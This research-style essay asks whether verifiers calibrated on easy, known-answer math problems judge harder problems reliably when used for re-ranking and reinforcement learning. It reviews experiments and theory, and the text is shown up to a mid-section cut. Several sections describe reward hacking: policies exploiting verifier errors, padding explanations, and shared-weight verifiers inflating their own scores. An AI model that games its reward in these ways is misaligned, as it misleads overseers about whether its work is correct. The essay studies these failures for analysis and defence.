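# Whether verifier calibration anchored on easy problems transfers to hard ones

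## Verifiers, known answers, and what it means for calibration to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train language models on mathematics and other multi-step reasoning tasks. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring solutions more probable. When the problem has a known answer, the rule can simply compare final answers. Many of the problems people most want solved have no known answer, so developers often use a verifier, which is a learned model that scores a solution's correctness without seeing the answer. Developers train the verifier on solutions already marked right or wrong, which come mostly from problems with known answers, and those problems tend to be easier. The question is whether the accuracy the verifier gains on them carries over to harder problems.

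Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, built a small version of this situation from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They kept the answers and worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, as if these were open problems. In one training setup, the model wrote solutions at all five levels, and the verifier was the only source of reward on the hard ones. If the verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution there, nothing else in the run would correct the mistake.

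### One solution, scored step by step

The policy is the model that writes the solutions and that training changes. The model that scores those solutions has several names. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists "verifier" and "evaluator" as alternatives to "reward model". "Verifier" is the narrower word, since a reward model may also score helpfulness or safety.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates step-by-step marking with a school algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Below are two solutions, with scores made up for illustration. They first differ at step 5, where the incorrect solution fails to multiply the 7 by 2.

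| Step | Sound solution | Score | Faulty solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | 0.99 | same | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.98 | same | 0.98 |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.97 | same | 0.97 |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.96 | same | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.20 |
| 6 | x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 7 | 0.50 |

A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that produces such a column by scoring each step, given the question and the steps before it. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score, the probability that its final answer is right. It might give 0.9 to the sound solution and 0.1 to the faulty one, without showing where the error is.

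Developers use known answers to train both kinds of verifier. For an ORM, they sample solutions from a policy and label each by comparing its final answer with the correct one, as described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). Step labels cost more. Lightman and colleagues paid people to produce about 800,000 of them, and gave those people the correct final answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tried the cheaper Monte Carlo method. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any of the eight reaches the known answer. A larger language model can label the steps instead, but the quality of the labels then depends on how accurate that model is on hard problems.

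### From step scores to one solution score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives 0.83 for the sound solution above and 0.09 for the faulty one. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The usual alternative is the minimum, which gives 0.95 and 0.20. The minimum can rank solutions well, but it is not the probability of anything about the whole solution. Length also affects the two rules differently, since twenty steps at 0.97 each have a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97.

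Neither rule suits a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step, so each score already covers the rest of the solution. If the chance of success is 0.5 after each of six steps, multiplying the scores gives less than 0.02, even though the chance is still 0.5. For these models, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score.

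### Choosing, voting and training

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. The policy does not change. Lightman and colleagues evaluate their verifiers this way, measuring the share of problems on which the chosen solution has the right final answer.

Weighted voting uses all N solutions. It adds up the verifier scores behind each final answer and picks the answer with the largest sum, whereas plain majority voting counts the solutions that reach each answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the formula for weighted voting. Each solution's score can be a product or a minimum. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training PRMs, reports better results from voting with minimum scores than from picking the solution with the highest minimum.

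Sun and colleagues give an example in which the weighting changes the outcome. A robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the problem asks for the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds at the same speed. The correct answer is 10 metres, but 139 of the sampled solutions gave 36 metres and 99 gave 10, so the majority vote was wrong. The scores summed to 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36 metres, so the weighted vote chose the correct answer.

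In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the policy write a group of solutions to the same problem and converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of solutions with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Adding 0.1 to every score in the group, or halving every score, doesn't change the advantages, so only relative scores within the group matter. This can cause trouble when all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Comparison with a known answer would score them all zero, and the group would have no effect on training. A verifier gives them slightly different scores, and the division makes the advantages as large as if the scores had differed widely.

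### Anchors, co-training and drift

A problem is an anchored item if the developers have its correct answer and use it to train or correct the verifier. For an unanchored item, the verifier's score is the only signal. In Sun and colleagues' setup, levels 1 to 3 are anchored and levels 4 and 5 are not.

A frozen verifier keeps the same weights throughout the policy's training run. Co-training instead updates the verifier and the policy in the same run, and it then matters a good deal whether they are separate models.

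*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and a separate reward model together. Each training step first updates the policy on the reward model's scores, then updates the reward model on a pair of solutions. One is a solution from the policy whose answer matches the reference, and the other is a copy that another language model has rewritten to end in a wrong answer. The reward model also takes the reference answer as input, so it is not a verifier in the sense used here. Still, the design shows how co-training depends on known answers, since without one the pair can't be built and the reward model gets no update from that problem.

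Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a single set of weights as both policy and verifier, on instruction following rather than mathematics. This removes the need for a second model. But while updates to a policy with a separate verifier can raise the reward only by changing the solutions, updates to shared weights can also raise it by making the scores more generous, and the training objective does not distinguish the two. Dash and colleagues therefore add examples with known labels, which they describe as an independent anchor for the verifier.

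Drift is a change in the verifier's scores during training without a corresponding change in correctness. A frozen verifier gives the same solution the same score throughout training, so its average score can drift only because the policy writes different solutions. A co-trained verifier can also drift on a fixed set of solutions. Developers can detect this by rescoring the set at intervals. In reward hacking, the policy raises the verifier's score without raising correctness.

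### Ranking and calibration

A verifier ranks well if it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. It is calibrated if its scores match how often solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions it scores 0.8 are correct. The table shows scores from three imaginary verifiers for six solutions, three of which are correct.

| Solution | Correct? | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 |
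|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| C | no | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| D | yes | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| E | no | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| F | no | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| **ECE (two bins)** | | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Three correct and three incorrect solutions make nine such pairs. Verifier 1 scores A and B above all three incorrect solutions, and D above E and F but below C. It ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. Verifier 2 puts the solutions in the same order, so its AUROC is the same.

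To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), we sort solutions into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of solutions in its bin. With two bins split at 0.5, Verifier 1 has four solutions in the upper bin, with an average score of 0.75 and three correct, so the gap is zero. The two solutions in its lower bin have an average score of 0.2 and neither is correct, so the gap is 0.2. Its ECE is (4 × 0 + 2 × 0.2)/6, or about 0.07. Verifier 2's solutions are all in the upper bin, with an average score of 0.925 but only half correct, so its ECE is 0.425. ECE depends on the choice of bins, heavily in small samples. With ten bins, each of Verifier 1's solutions is alone in its bin and its ECE rises to 0.30.

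The Brier score is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the truth, counting correct as 1 and incorrect as 0, so lower is better. It needs no bins, and it penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. This is useful because a verifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for choosing a solution, as Verifier 3 is. Verifier 3's calibration also depends on the share of correct solutions in this sample. On a set where only a tenth of the solutions are correct, a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0.4.

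How useful a reported figure is depends on whether the test compares solutions to the same problem and on what it counts as "correct". If a test pools solutions from many problems, a verifier can reach a good AUROC by giving high scores to easy problems and low scores to hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among eight solutions to the same problem. The definition of "correct" can also change which verifier does better. Sun and colleagues tested a PRM and an ORM on balanced sets, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The PRM was more accurate at judging steps (80.4% against 64.3%), but the ORM was more accurate at judging final answers (71.7% against 63.5%).

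### What "transfer" can mean

Suppose a verifier has a high AUROC and a low ECE on easy, anchored problems. The weakest claim of transfer is that the verifier also ranks solutions to hard problems well. Researchers can test this on hard problems whose answers they know but withheld from the verifier's training. Best-of-N selection needs only good ranking within each problem, which is also most of what GRPO needs.

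A stronger claim is that the verifier's probabilities are right on hard problems too. This matters wherever someone uses the score as a number, for instance to decide whether to accept an answer at all. Dash and colleagues let their verifier vote several times on each requirement and turn the result into a new training label if at least 75% of the votes are yes, or at most 37.5%. Cut-offs like these are only as good as the calibration behind them. The robot problem is a small example of the first claim holding without the second. The scores picked the right answer, but they summed to 35 over 238 solutions, of which 99 had the right answer; calibrated scores would have summed to something near 99. (One printed example cannot establish that the verifier is miscalibrated in general.)

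The third claim is that ranking and calibration both stay good while a policy trains against the verifier. Testing this requires measuring both on-policy, on the solutions the policy is currently producing, and repeating the measurements as training continues. Dash and colleagues likewise ask for calibration on the current policy's outputs as well as on a held-out set. A frozen verifier can pass a test on fixed solutions and still fail this one, because training has moved the policy to solutions unlike those in the fixed set.

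On one view, checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a verifier trained on problems with known answers will still score solutions to harder problems well enough to improve a policy. The verifier will make mistakes on those problems, but a policy can learn from imperfect scores as long as correct solutions usually score higher than incorrect ones.

On the other view, the verifier's errors grow on unanchored items, where no known answer corrects them, and good results on anchored items do not reveal this. Training reinforces the solutions that score highest, so a policy trained against the verifier for long enough will produce the wrong solutions that the verifier overrates.

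## The case that a verifier trained on easy problems can judge hard ones

Much of the case rests on the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Sun and colleagues start from this asymmetry and cite classic results in computer science to support it.

The asymmetry is larger for some problems than for others. In the fraction problem above, anyone can check the answer 14 by substitution, since 14/35 is 2/5. Counting problems rarely have such a shortcut. To confirm that there are 36 arrangements, a checker has to count them again or go through the argument. The classic results also concern exact checking procedures, whereas a verifier is a trained network that estimates correctness. Even where a quick check exists, training on easy solutions may not have taught the network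 to perform it.

Another argument is that hard solutions consist largely of the same kinds of steps as easy ones. Sun and colleagues discuss a level 4 problem that asks how many sides a regular polygon has if its interior angle is 6.5 times its exterior angle. The solution uses the textbook facts that the interior angles of an n-sided polygon add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees and the exterior angles add up to 360. So (n − 2) × 180 = 6.5 × 360, which gives n − 2 = 13 and n = 15. Any of these steps could appear in an easy problem. The hard part is choosing them, which the policy has already done by the time the verifier scores the solution.

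A verifier trained only on levels 1 to 3 gave this solution a score of 0.75. It gave 0.0006 to a wrong solution that set up a false equation, concluded that no such polygon exists and answered 0. Of the sampled solutions, 132 answered 0 and 94 answered 15, so the majority vote was wrong. The verifier's scores added up to 17.3 for the solutions that answered 15 and 0.03 for those that answered 0. Sun and colleagues present the example to illustrate how a verifier can help, so it is not evidence of how often verifiers help.

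They also have more systematic evidence about steps. They trained an ORM only on whether final answers were right or wrong, and its judgements agreed more closely with a PRM's than with the true final-answer labels. Their explanation, taken from earlier work on easier problems, is that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. If that is right, both kinds of verifier learn something that easy and hard solutions have in common.

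The results by subject are also consistent with this. The verifiers transferred best on algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst on counting and probability. One guess is that algebra relies on a small set of rules that recur at every level, while errors in counting problems often come from the setup. Sun and colleagues did not test why the subjects differ.

### Choosing among solutions to hard problems

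The main experiments use Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (7b and 34b). Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both policies and verifiers on levels 1 to 3 only. The step labels came from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues built, in one set of experiments and from Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled dataset, in another. The test set was MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, with 238 at levels 1 to 3 and 262 at levels 4 and 5.

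On the hard problems, a single random solution from the 34b policy was right about 10% of the time. When a 34b PRM trained on the human labels chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 solutions per problem, its choice was right about 24% of the time. So the scores clearly help identify correct solutions to hard problems. But a plain majority vote, which needs no verifier, was right about 26% of the time. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores raised this to about 29%, a gain of roughly eight problems out of 262.

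Sun and colleagues got better results from a verifier trained on both step labels and final-answer labels, which they call an outcome and process reward model (OPRM). The table compares the percentage of problems solved by majority voting and by OPRM-weighted voting. The weighted figures for levels 4 and 5 are approximations derived from the overall and easy results.

| Policy | OPRM | Levels 1–3, majority | Levels 1–3, weighted | Levels 4–5, majority | Levels 4–5, weighted |
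|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 7b | 56.8 | 63.2 | 19.2 | 24.2 |
| 7b | 34b | 56.8 | 66.5 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| 34b | 7b | 68.5 | 72.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| 34b | 34b | 68.5 | 74.4 | 26.4 | 32.5 |

The bottom row corresponds to the paper's best-known result, 52.5% on all of MATH500, compared with about 46.5% for majority voting. The verifier helped on hard problems in all four pairings, even when it was much smaller than the policy. The pairings share the same 262 problems, so they are not independent tests, but chance would be unlikely to favour the verifier every time.

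Sun and colleagues say weighted voting helps more on harder problems, and conclude that verifiers generalise from easy to hard better than policies do. The first claim is true in relative terms. In the bottom row, weighting raised the number of problems solved by about 23% at the hard levels and 9% at the easy ones. But in percentage points the gains are nearly equal, at 6.1 and 5.9.

The comparison with policies is less convincing, since the policies also transferred well. The 7b policy solved 32 of the hard problems after fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3 of PRM800K, and 26 after fine-tuning on all five levels. The experiments establish that a verifier trained on easy problems helps, but they do not show how much accuracy it lost by never training on hard ones, because there is no re-ranking result for a verifier trained on all five levels.

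The benefit was much smaller with automatic labels. A 7b PRM trained on Math-Shepherd raised hard accuracy from about 22% to 23%, a difference of three or four problems. An ORM trained in the same series gained about 1.5 points over majority voting on easy problems and nothing on hard ones. These differences are too small to read much into, but we would expect this pattern if transfer were failing.

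Another reason for caution is that weighted voting starts from the majority vote, which is already fairly good. Best-of-N selection, which relies on the verifier alone, did worse. For the 34b policy, the OPRM's top choice on hard problems was right about 27% of the time, roughly the same as majority voting, and the plain PRM's top choice did worse than majority voting. Sun and colleagues suggest that selecting so strongly for high scores may have favoured solutions that the verifier overrates.

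Both methods also need the policy to find a correct solution at least once. For many level 5 problems, it found no correct solution even in a large number of samples, so no verifier could have helped. The results therefore concern problems that are hard for the policy but that it can sometimes solve.

### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems graded as introductory, interview or competition level. They trained an ORM on introductory problems and used it to choose among programs written by Code Llama, an open model for code. They tested it on 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. Under the stricter of their two measures, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

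The 34b model solved 10 interview problems (3.3%) with a single sample and 32 (10.7%) when the ORM chose among 16 samples. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, may be a fairer baseline. It solved 18 problems (6%), and chance alone is unlikely to explain the verifier's lead over it. The 7b model went from 8 interview problems to 15.

On competition problems, both models went from solving none to solving 3 out of 100. That is too few to support a claim about the hardest grade, although the low score is mostly due to the policy failing to produce correct programs. The 34b model's 16 samples included a correct program for only 8 competition problems, compared with 55 interview problems and 44 introductory ones. The ORM chose a correct program for 30 of the 44 introductory problems (68%), 32 of the 55 interview problems (58%) and 3 of the 8 competition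 problems (38%). Some of this fall would occur even if the verifier were equally good at every difficulty, because harder problems usually have fewer correct programs among the 16.

Still, unlike MATH, APPS requires the verifier to pick out a correct solution without help from a vote, because programs have no short final answers to tally.

### Training a policy on the scores

Re-ranking leaves the policy as it is. Sun and colleagues also used the easy-trained PRM as a reward, to see whether the policy itself would improve on hard problems. They compared three training methods, all with the 7b model:

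- ReST-EM samples solutions, keeps those with the right answer and fine-tunes the policy on them.
- Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) forms pairs of better and worse solutions, and trains the policy to make the better one in each pair more likely.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new solutions throughout training and rewards each one.

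The table shows how many of the 262 hard problems were solved after each run, with one greedy solution per problem. In the middle column, the policy and PRM were trained on PRM800K. In the last column, the PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd and the policy on MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT.

| Training run | Reward on hard problems | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 32 (12.2%) | 39 (14.9%) |
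| ReST-EM, easy problems | – | 33 (12.6%) | 38 (14.5%) |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems | – | 32 (12.2%) | 42 (16.0%) |
| PPO, easy problems | – | 37 (14.1%) | 40 (15.3%) |
| Iterative DPO, all problems | PRM | – | 28 (10.7%) |
| PPO, all problems | PRM | 39 (14.9%) | 42 (16.0%) |
| ReST-EM, all problems | known answers | 23 (8.8%) | – |
| Iterative DPO, all problems | known answers | 30 (11.5%) | 32 (12.2%) |
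| PPO, all problems | known answers | 28 (10.7%) | 35 (13.4%) |

The most favourable result comes from the PPO run on all problems with PRM800K labels. Overall accuracy on MATH500 rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, but most of the gain was on easy problems, where correct answers rose from 67 to 108 out of 238. On hard problems they rose from 32 to 39. PPO on easy problems alone had already reached 37, so adding the hard problems and the PRM together added two correct answers.

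An accuracy of around 14% on 262 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or five to six problems, so a difference of two problems is well within it. The gain of seven over the starting policy is harder to assess because both policies attempted the same problems. The standard error of the net change is therefore roughly the square root of the number of problems whose result changed in either direction. A net gain of seven exceeds two standard errors only if about a dozen results or fewer changed. Sun and colleagues do not report that number, but it was probably larger, since PPO greatly altered how the policy wrote.

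The difference between the two PPO runs would be hard to interpret even if it were larger, because the runs differ in two ways. The run on easy problems used only known answers as its reward. The run on all problems added the hard problems and the PRM's scores on both easy and hard problems. Accuracy on easy problems also rose, from 42.0% to 45.4%, which suggests that the PRM was helping there. Isolating the effect of judging hard problems would require a PPO run on easy problems with the PRM, which the paper doesn't include.

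The Math-Shepherd runs come closer to such a comparison. PPO on all problems with the PRM reached 34.0% on MATH500, the paper's headline result for reinforcement learning. Iterative DPO, using the PRM and known answers on easy problems alone, also reached 34.0%, with the same 42 hard problems solved. So reaching 34.0% did not require the verifier to score any hard problems during training.

After iterative DPO training on all problems, the policy solved 28 hard problems, down from 39 before training. This drop is doubtful evidence against transfer, because all five runs that trained on every level with known answers also ended below their starting policy on hard problems. Something about training this policy on these problems seems to have been unhelpful, whether or not the reward was accurate.

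In the DPO run, each solution's score was the PRM's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the final answer was right. Two solutions formed a training pair only if their scores differed by more than 1. On a hard problem without a known answer, solutions have only PRM scores, which cannot differ by more than 1. Sun and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for hard problems, so it is unclear how they formed pairs there.

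With PPO, the policy solved 39 hard problems with the PRM and 28 without it in one series, and 42 and 35 in the other. These results don't show that the PRM was a better reward than the known answers, because the runs with known answers used no PRM on the easy problems either, which was also the flaw in the earlier comparison. A PRM could have an advantage, because comparing final answers also rewards a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

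### Why the re-ranking results count for more

In re-ranking, majority voting and weighted voting use the same solutions from the same policy, but only weighted voting uses the verifier's scores, so any improvement over majority voting must come from those scores. The gain on hard problems was also larger, at about 16 problems for the 34b policy with OPRM. By the square-root rule above, that gain would be two standard errors even if 64 problems had changed.

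In reinforcement learning, the policy can improve for reasons unrelated to how well the verifier judges hard solutions. Sun and colleagues show the policy's solutions to one problem before and after PPO. The problem asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The policy answered 6 both times (the right answer is 864), but after training it wrote in short lines, most of them beginning with "So". They suggest that this large shift in style may explain why PPO worked so well from a weak starting policy. Rewards on easy problems could presumably have produced much of this shift.

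The reinforcement learning runs also used known answers to hard problems indirectly. Sun and colleagues kept the version of the policy that was most accurate on 500 validation problems drawn from all five levels. Developers working on open problems could not do this at the hard levels, because they would not have the answers. Keeping only the best version also hides what happens later in a run, when the policy might learn to exploit the verifier.

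The experiments by Sun and colleagues support only the weakest claim of transfer, that the verifier still ranks solutions to harder problems usefully. Neither kind of experiment tests calibration. Dividing all of the verifier's scores on a problem by ten would not change the weighted vote or the best-of-N choice, and the reinforcement learning results give only the policy's accuracy.

### Verifiers that reason before they score

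The verifiers in these experiments output a score directly. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called ThinkPRM that writes out its reasoning about each step before labeling it correct or incorrect. This bears on the argument from easy checking because a verifier that can work through a calculation may be able to perform checks that one scoring directly would miss.

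The training data came from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which checked solutions from PRM800K. Several reasoning models were fine-tuned on 1,000 of these written checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. The selected checks were not too long, and their step labels all matched the human labels. For comparison, a conventional PRM was trained from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K.

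Unlike Sun and colleagues' training data, PRM800K covers hard MATH problems as well as easy ones, so this experiment tests transfer to other, often harder sources. ThinkPRM did better than the conventional PRM at choosing solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, and at finding errors in olympiad-level solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark. On MATH problems, its advantage was mainly at levels 3 to 5.

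It also did better outside mathematics, although both verifiers had trained only on mathematical solutions. It led by 8 percentage points (about seven questions) on a set of 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points (nine problems) on 200 programming problems. The conventional PRM's performance on physics fell sharply when it had 32 solutions to choose from, so training on more mathematical labels had evidently not made it reliable in a new subject.

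These results are encouraging for transfer, but the ability to judge hard problems may not have come from the labels. ThinkPRM's base models could already reason at length, and 1,000 examples are unlikely to have taught them much new mathematics. Without fine-tuning, they often failed to give a usable verdict. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Fine-tuning greatly reduced these failures in most of the models, which probably explains much of the improvement.

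On that reading, a small number of anchored items can be enough to turn a capable model into a verifier, and which problems it can judge depends mostly on what the model could already do. Llemma had also trained on a lot of mathematics before Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on levels 1 to 3, so the same may be partly true of their verifiers. That would explain why labels on easy problems help so much, but it gives less reason to expect transfer to problems the base model cannot follow.

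Written reasoning also complicates the argument from shared steps, which treats a hard solution as a series of familiar steps that the verifier can judge one by one. Khalifa and colleagues found that after ThinkPRM labelled one step incorrect, it was more likely to label the following steps incorrect too. So a verifier that judges each kind of step well in short solutions could do worse on the same steps in a long one.

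## The case that errors collect where no answers are known

Sun and colleagues trained their verifiers on no labelled solutions to hard problems, so nothing in that training directly penalised a bad judgement on one. The case against transfer starts there:

1. Known answers constrain the verifier only on anchored items.
2. Many different verifiers fit the anchored items equally well but disagree on other items.
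3. Training makes a policy do more of whatever raises the reward, whether or not it is correct.
4. So as training continues, the verifier's errors grow on the unanchored items.

### Two verifiers with the same loss

Suppose Verifier A gives 1 to valid solutions and 0 to all others. Verifier B does the same on easy problems, but on hard problems it also gives 1 to invalid solutions that look plausible. Suppose also that on hard problems, 20% of the policy's solutions are valid and another 70% are invalid but look plausible.

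| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on anchored items | 0 | 0 |
| Mean reward on hard problems | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Accepted hard solutions that are correct | 100% | 22% |
| AUROC on hard problems | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The anchored loss is an average over the n anchored solutions, where ℓ is any penalty for a mismatch between score and label:

anchored loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(scoreᵢ, labelᵢ)

Every term depends on a score for an easy problem, and A and B give the same scores on easy problems. Adding more easy problems only adds more terms that are equal for A and B.

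The two verifiers would train different policies. If the policy raises its share of valid solutions from 20% to 30% without writing more plausible text, its reward rises by 0.10 under A and not at all under B. If it stops solving hard problems and writes plausible text every time, its reward is 1.0 under B and 0 under A. In a GRPO group where B accepts seven of eight solutions, each accepted solution gets an advantage of 0.38, whether or not it is correct.

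Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor using only the training record can distinguish a run without accepted errors from one with many. They hold the verifier fixed and vary which of the accepted responses are really correct. Because training depends only on the verifier's output, the same random choices lead to the same responses, rewards and updates in every case. The result assumes that nobody knows anything else about the task. In mathematics people often do know more, as when they can check an answer by substituting it back into an equation.

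### How far a correction spreads

Known answers constrain only the anchored items as far as the loss is concerned, but a network uses the same weights for easy and hard problems. A training step of size η on an easy item changes the score s of a hard solution by roughly

change in s(hard) ≈ −η ∇s(hard) · ∇loss(easy)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the verifier overrates an easy solution and a hard one because of the same feature, correcting the easy score also lowers the hard one. If the gradients have nothing in common, the hard score stays where it was.

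Moya and colleagues corrected a policy rather than a verifier, and saw the corrections spread. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. The researchers audited some of the accepted responses to see whether they were truly correct, and pushed the policy away from the errors they found. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% of responses to test prompts were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

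That is good evidence against a strict reading of the first premise. However, every accepted response had the same chance of being audited. Moya and colleagues note that their method for estimating the correction from a sample gives no guarantee for responses that have no chance of being audited, and solutions to open problems have no such chance.

### Whether verifiers that agree on easy items differ elsewhere

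*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such predictors can behave very differently in use. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that near-optimal predictors look alike on data from the training domain, so testing them on more of it does not help tell them apart.

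Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested this with reward models for summaries and dialogue. For each task and model size, they trained 25 models that differed only in their random seeds, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. Accuracy on held-out data varied little, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. On summaries, the models' rankings diverged further after a policy was trained against one of them.

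Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because several of the 16 responses may have been about equally good and the models matched human preferences only about 65 to 71% of the time on those two tasks. Verifiers may have less room to disagree about mathematical correctness, which is less a matter of taste.

However, *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts between training and test data, reports little extra variation between training runs after a shift. Excluding two datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on unshifted data. This may be because each dataset has several training domains, plus shifted validation data for choosing a model. The equivalent for a verifier would be anchored items at several levels of difficulty and a few hard problems with known answers.

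### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. Here the source domain S is solutions to easy problems, the target domain T is solutions to hard ones, and the classifier h is a verifier that accepts or rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in a class H satisfies

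error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + 4√[(2D log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- The error on S is the share of easy solutions the verifier misjudges, which known answers can measure.
- The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two verifiers in H disagree on easy solutions and on hard ones. It is twice the largest such difference for any pair. Estimating it requires solutions from both domains but no labels.
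- The square-root term allows for estimating the divergence from m solutions per domain. D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is.
- The last term, λ, is the error on S plus the error on T for whichever verifier in H has the smallest total.

Verifiers A and B agree on every easy solution and disagree on 70% of hard ones, so if they were the whole class, ½ d would be 0.7. Since A makes no mistakes, λ would be zero. Without the square-root term, the bound allows an error of up to 0.7 on hard problems. B's error is exactly 0.7 and A's is zero, so the bound holds for both and does not help in choosing between them.

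The bound guarantees that a verifier with low error on easy problems will have low error on hard ones if the other three terms are small. It does not predict failure when they are large. Nobody can measure λ without answers to hard problems. The square-root term is too large to be useful for a very flexible class, because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, even when the number of solutions equals the VC dimension. The bound also applies to one fixed set of hard solutions, but training a policy changes the solutions it writes.

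### Which errors training amplifies

Verifier B rewards valid solutions and plausible invalid ones equally, so it is not obvious that training would favour the invalid ones. Moya and colleagues work through a simple case with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable weight. If the first two have probabilities g and h, the log odds of the error against the correct response change at the rate

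(1 − g − h)(h − g)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05. The wrong response therefore becomes more likely relative to the correct one, and further algebra shows that correctness falls from the start while reward rises. If the policy had instead been right 70% of the time and plausibly wrong 20%, the same verifier would have made it more accurate. In this model, training favours whichever accepted response is already more common, which on hard problems is often a wrong one. A language model may not follow the formula, because the same weights produce all its responses.

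In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied which verifier errors do damage. They trained a policy against deliberately flawed verifiers. The policy had to explain the decisions of access-control programs by citing the features responsible, and the researchers could compute the true reasons exactly.

When one verifier did not penalise irrelevant reasons, the policy began to cite far too many of them. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the score the verifier gave it reached 0.940. Random noise mostly weakened the training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues report no harm from flaws that largely preserved the ranking of explanations, although one run with such a verifier ended about 0.10 below the exact-reward run with the same seed.

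They conclude that training exploits a verifier that overrates something the policy can learn to do. In replications, training with the verifier that ignored padding reduced accuracy in all ten runs, though by widely varying amounts. These verifiers were designed by hand, so the experiment does not show how often a learned verifier has such a flaw. The result narrows the third premise, because a verifier that underrates good solutions slows learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

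### Three channels of drift

The verifier's scores on unanchored items can come apart from correctness through three channels.

**Undirected change.** During training, a verifier's weights can move in directions that leave the anchored loss unchanged, and its scores on hard problems may go up or down as a result. A verifier could move from A to B this way without any sign of it on the anchored items.

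**Self-inflation.** When policy and verifier share weights θ, the policy π and the reward r both depend on θ, and the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

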